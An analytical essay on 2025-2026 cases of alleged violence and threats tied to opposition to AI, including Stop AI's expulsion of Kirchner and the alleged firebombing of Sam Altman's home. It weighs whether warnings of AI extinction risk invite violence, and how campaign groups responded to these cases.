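On 16 November 2025, Kirchner argued with other organisers about the wording of messages for a demonstration and walked out. Matthew Hall, whom members had elected leader less than three weeks earlier, says that Kirchner confronted him that evening and demanded access to the group's money. Hall refused because he was worried about how Kirchner might use it. According to Hall, Kirchner then punched him several times in the head. Another organiser, Wynd Kaufmyn, went with Hall to the hospital but had not seen the alleged assault. Hall says that Kirchner seemed sorry the next morning but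 also told him, "The nonviolence ship has sailed for me."

Stop AI expelled Kirchner. Members also called the San Francisco police to say they were worried about what he might do, but nothing came of it. When he missed a court hearing over his February arrest, colleagues went to his flat and found it unlocked and empty. They called the police again, and warned several AI companies that they didn't know where he was and that he might be dangerous. On Friday 21 November, OpenAI told staff at its San Francisco headquarters to shelter in place. Goldman reports that callers had told police Kirchner was threatening to go to the company's offices and "murder people". PauseAI publicly disavowed him.

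Kirchner was still missing in April 2026. Reporters could not reach him, and nobody knows whether he intended to hurt anyone at OpenAI.

Stop AI did most of what a small group can do in this position. Hall kept control of the money, the group removed Kirchner within days, and its members reported him, one of their own founders, to the police and to the companies they were protesting against. That must have been embarrassing, and it gave their critics a story to use against them. It was also a serious step, because it made Kirchner publicly known as a possible murderer on evidence that no court had tested. But staying silent would have been much harder to defend, because the members knew him well, had heard that he was giving up nonviolence and could not find him.

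The groups were less successful at noticing trouble early. One fellow campaigner had sometimes encouraged Kirchner to calm down, and an adviser to Stop AI later wrote that he felt responsible for not realising how far Kirchner might go. However, many activists are intense, and very few attack their colleagues. Expelling Kirchner also made Stop AI less likely to know where he was, but the group could hardly have kept a man who had allegedly beaten its leader.

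### The attack on Sam Altman's home

The suspect in an attack about five months later was someone the groups barely knew. In *Criminal Complaint*, FBI agent Villalobos (2026) alleges that early on 10 April 2026 Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a firebomb at Altman's home, setting fire to a gate. He then allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters and told security staff that he had come to burn it down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there, and nobody was hurt.

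Villalobos also describes a document that police found on the suspect, which named other AI executives and discussed "our impending extinction". In it he allegedly wrote that if he was going to urge others to kill, he had to "lead by example and show that I am fully sincere". Tech Policy Press reports that before the attack he told reporters in an interview for a podcast that AI would probably end the human race.

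If Moreno-Gama wrote the document, he treated violence as proof of sincerity. Klinghoffer had made a similar assumption about abortion opponents who refused to use violence. But an attack shows at most how strongly the attacker believes something. It gives nobody else a reason to think the belief is true or that the attack will help.

State prosecutors charged Moreno-Gama with attempted arson and with the attempted murder of Altman and a security guard. He could face 19 years to life in prison, according to the Associated Press' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home charged with attempted murder* (2026). He also faces federal charges of attempting to destroy property with explosives and possessing an unregistered firearm, a legal category that includes incendiary devices. In a press release, *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company*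 (2026), the US Attorney said he would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed it was meant to change public policy or coerce officials.

His public defender, Diamond Ward, called the case "a property crime at best" and said the defendant had been having an acute mental health crisis (Bloomberg Government, *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*, 2026). He pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May, the Associated Press reported. In June, police were trying to identify a woman who they thought might have helped him (Maxwell, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, 2026).

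The case had not reached trial by July. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home appears in court* (2026) reports that a judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August. Ward said then that Moreno-Gama had been acutely psychotic during the attack and was receiving treatment. He had a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion (treatment in place of prosecution), but his lawyers were not asking for it at that stage.

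### What the groups knew about Moreno-Gama

Some commentators called Moreno-Gama a PauseAI activist. In its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), PauseAI condemned the attack and described its contact with him. He had joined the group's public chat server on Discord about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, but moderators warned him about one they thought was ambiguous. He had no role in the group and attended none of its events.

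Goldman quotes one of his posts, from December 2025: "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." This looks sinister after the attack, but someone could have written the same words to get people to join a march.

He had also joined Stop AI's online forum, where he introduced himself and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" Stop AI says it gave him "a firm 'yes'" and that he then stopped using the forum, several months before the attack.

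Both groups enforced their rules, but this did not prevent what allegedly followed. Stop AI's answer kept talk of violence off its forum, but it also ended the group's contact with him. In hindsight, a moderator could have asked him privately why he wanted to know. He might have explained himself or talked to someone who could have changed his mind, but he might equally have lied or left. Each group had also seen only part of his behaviour, because he posted the ambiguous message on one forum and the question about violence on the other.

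Even someone who had seen both would have had little to give the police, and if a forum reported every user its moderators worried about, most of the people reported would be harmless. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one of a forum's 10,000 users will become violent, and that moderators have a test that is sure to identify him and wrongly flags only 1% of the others. They will flag about 101 people, 100 of whom are harmless. No real test is nearly that accurate, since people frightened about extinction often write in urgent language.

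Kirchner's case is the better comparison. His colleagues met him regularly, controlled something he wanted and heard him renounce nonviolence, whereas PauseAI's moderators had 34 messages from Moreno-Gama, whom they had apparently never met. Moderators of an open forum can delete posts, warn people and ban them, but they can't see what someone does after logging off, and anyone they ban can read the same arguments elsewhere. Vetting volunteers doesn't help much either, because it applies only to people who want to volunteer. Elmore told Goldman that Moreno-Gama had not got any further in joining the organisation.

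PauseAI banned him after hearing of the attack, which was too late to protect anyone but made the group's position clear. A moderator began deleting his messages, as was normal for a banned user, but stopped when colleagues realised that investigators might need them. PauseAI disclosed this itself. Finishing the deletion would have destroyed possible evidence and looked like a cover-up, so any group with a public forum should decide in advance to keep such records.

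Other organisations also condemned the attack. Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, said that violence and intimidation "have no place in the conversation about the future of AI" (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026, *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman*). His words matter more than most because the institute is PauseAI's largest single funder.

### Other threats and attacks

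Reports of anti-AI violence in 2026 often group people with different motives. Two days after the firebombing, two people allegedly fired at Altman's house from a car, but Fortune (2026) reported that it was unclear whether he was their target. An online post, *Public AI Blow Back*, reproduces a Wall Street Journal account of a man who entered Anthropic's lobby on 15 April and told a guard that an executive was "going to be killed" and that he needed to warn someone. Neither account connects the incident to fear of extinction.

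Another attack had a clearer motive. On 6 April, four days before the firebombing, someone fired 13 shots into the home of Ron Gibson, a city councillor in Indianapolis. The shooter left a note that read "No Data Centers" and did not mention human extinction. Gibson had recently supported a data centre in his district that residents opposed because of its effects on the environment and the neighbourhood.

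The Soufan Center's *Violent Threats and Data Center Resistance Accelerate* (2026) found that some of the most threatening language arose over local decisions about building data centres, and that anti-AI content online showed growing anger about inequality and about indifferent companies and governments. Clara Broekaert, an analyst at the centre, said that threats increasingly named the officials who approve projects, according to the Miami Herald. The argument that AI could cause a catastrophe has little to do with these officials. Blocking a data centre can satisfy someone who only wants it kept out of his town, but if the company builds it elsewhere, someone who fears extinction has gained nothing.

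Lawful opposition to data centres has also had some success. The Week's *AI* reports that Americans stopped or delayed $64 billion worth of them in two years, and that voters in Festus, Missouri, removed local politicians who had approved one.

Moreno-Gama's motives may have been mixed. The Week reports that he had posted about "Luigi-ing tech CEOs", a reference to Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors accuse of murdering the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare in December 2024. That killing had nothing to do with AI. In a poll taken about a week later, 41% of voters under 30 called it completely or somewhat acceptable. In 2026, someone who feared extinction could therefore find approval for shooting executives without getting it from anyone in the AI safety movement.

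### Whether warnings of extinction invite violence

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026) reports that some Silicon Valley figures accused critics of AI of inspiring political violence after the attack. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who has long followed PauseAI and Stop AI, made the charge more carefully. She accepts that Elmore has never advocated violence. But she told Goldman that when well-known people keep insisting that extinction is imminent, nobody should be surprised if a listener does something extreme. She said young and anxious followers "can be radicalized by apocalyptic AI rhetoric" even if nobody calls for violence. She thought OpenAI's lockdown in November 2025 should have been a warning.

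Kirchner's case gives this some support, since his friends thought the strain of expecting everyone's death was affecting him. Hall, who leads Stop AI, seems to have drawn a similar lesson. After Kirchner disappeared, Hall said the group would offer a more hopeful message "rather than just trying to scare people, even if the truth is scary". Outsiders can't dismiss the worry as an industry talking point when the leader of a group that believes in the danger seems to share it.

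Jordyn Abrams, who studies extremism at George Washington University, argues in Tech Policy Press that people who expect the end of the world tolerate more risk and are more willing to support extreme acts. She also cites the Zizians, a small group linked to six deaths, whose leader reportedly came to see AI as a threat and accepted violence as a way to stop it. But the dead include a landlord and a US Border Patrol agent, and it is hard to see how killing them could have been an attempt to stop AI, which weakens the example.

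Abrams mentions a 2022 poll in which nearly 40% of Americans said they were living in the end times. That is around 100 million people, and almost none of them have attacked anyone, so apocalyptic belief is not enough to make a person violent. Weiss-Blatt could reply that she is talking about a tiny minority. If, to use invented numbers, frightening language raised the chance that a listener commits an attack from 1 in 10 million to 2 in 10 million, there would be ten more attacks among 100 million listeners, even though the language moved almost none of them to violence. Nobody has measured the real effect, and attacks are so rare that measuring it would be very difficult.

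Mauro Lubrano, a lecturer at the University of Bath, studied anti-technology violence for his book *Stop the Machines*. The grievances he describes behind it include anger about lost jobs and inequality, a feeling that machines are taking away people's identity and freedom, and a belief that technology threatens humanity or nature. Much of this violence is older than the campaign against AI risk. For example, Italian anarchists shot the head of a nuclear company in the leg in 2012, and a Mexican group began attacking nanotechnology researchers in 2011.

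Lubrano told Goldman that groups that want to destroy technology by force differ clearly from groups that want to regulate or pause it. He thinks it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of campaign groups, and warns that ignoring people's concerns can breed resentment. His example is the Luddites, English textile workers who began breaking machines in the early nineteenth century after nobody listened to their complaints. His research is good evidence that anti-technology violence can occur without predictions of extinction from AI, but such predictions could still do harm by adding a new source of fear to the old ones.

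Campaigners also reply, as Yudkowsky has argued, that the decision to give a true warning can't depend on how the most disturbed listener will react. If it did, nobody could warn the public about a pandemic or a dangerous medicine. Ward's account of her client strengthens this reply, because if he was psychotic, he might have misread even a very cautious warning. What he had read could still have influenced whom he chose to attack, however.

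The complaint about rhetoric also applies to the industry, and Abrams includes AI executives in hers. She quotes Altman's warning to the Senate that if the technology goes wrong "it can go quite wrong", and Elon Musk's description of AI as a fundamental risk to civilisation. Hours after the attack, Altman published a photograph of his husband and their small child, hoping it would deter the next attacker. He wrote that fear about AI "is justified", but asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics", according to Lozano and Oyekanmi. His request is reasonable, and he evidently did not think it required anyone to deny the danger.

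PauseAI also argues that groups like itself make violence less likely. Without them, it says, there would be "isolated, desperate individuals acting alone", with nobody to urge restraint. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, told Goldman that the group's work gives people "something other than violence to do". This fits a common view among researchers that people with a grievance are more likely to turn violent when they think they have no lawful way left to address it.

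The two cases don't offer this theory much support. Moreno-Gama could have joined lawful campaigning for two years but took no part in it. Kirchner helped to run a campaign and lost patience with its slow progress. But anyone these groups did steer away from violence would not appear in a news report. Researchers could learn more by asking members what they would otherwise have done, though people may be reluctant to admit they had considered violence. An outlet probably also works better if it sometimes gets results, as it did for the voters in Festus.

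People who warn about extinction can reduce the risk of violence without hiding what they believe. The claim that AI may kill everyone is not a call to violence, but a listener is more likely to consider violence if he also hears that politics is hopeless, that no time is left and that particular researchers are murderers. Speakers can often leave these other claims out, because they are separate from the danger and frequently exaggerated. Someone who thinks politics will probably fail can say so, but should explain in the same speech why violence would not succeed either, because a frightened listener may never look up a policy on violence that appears only on the speaker's website.
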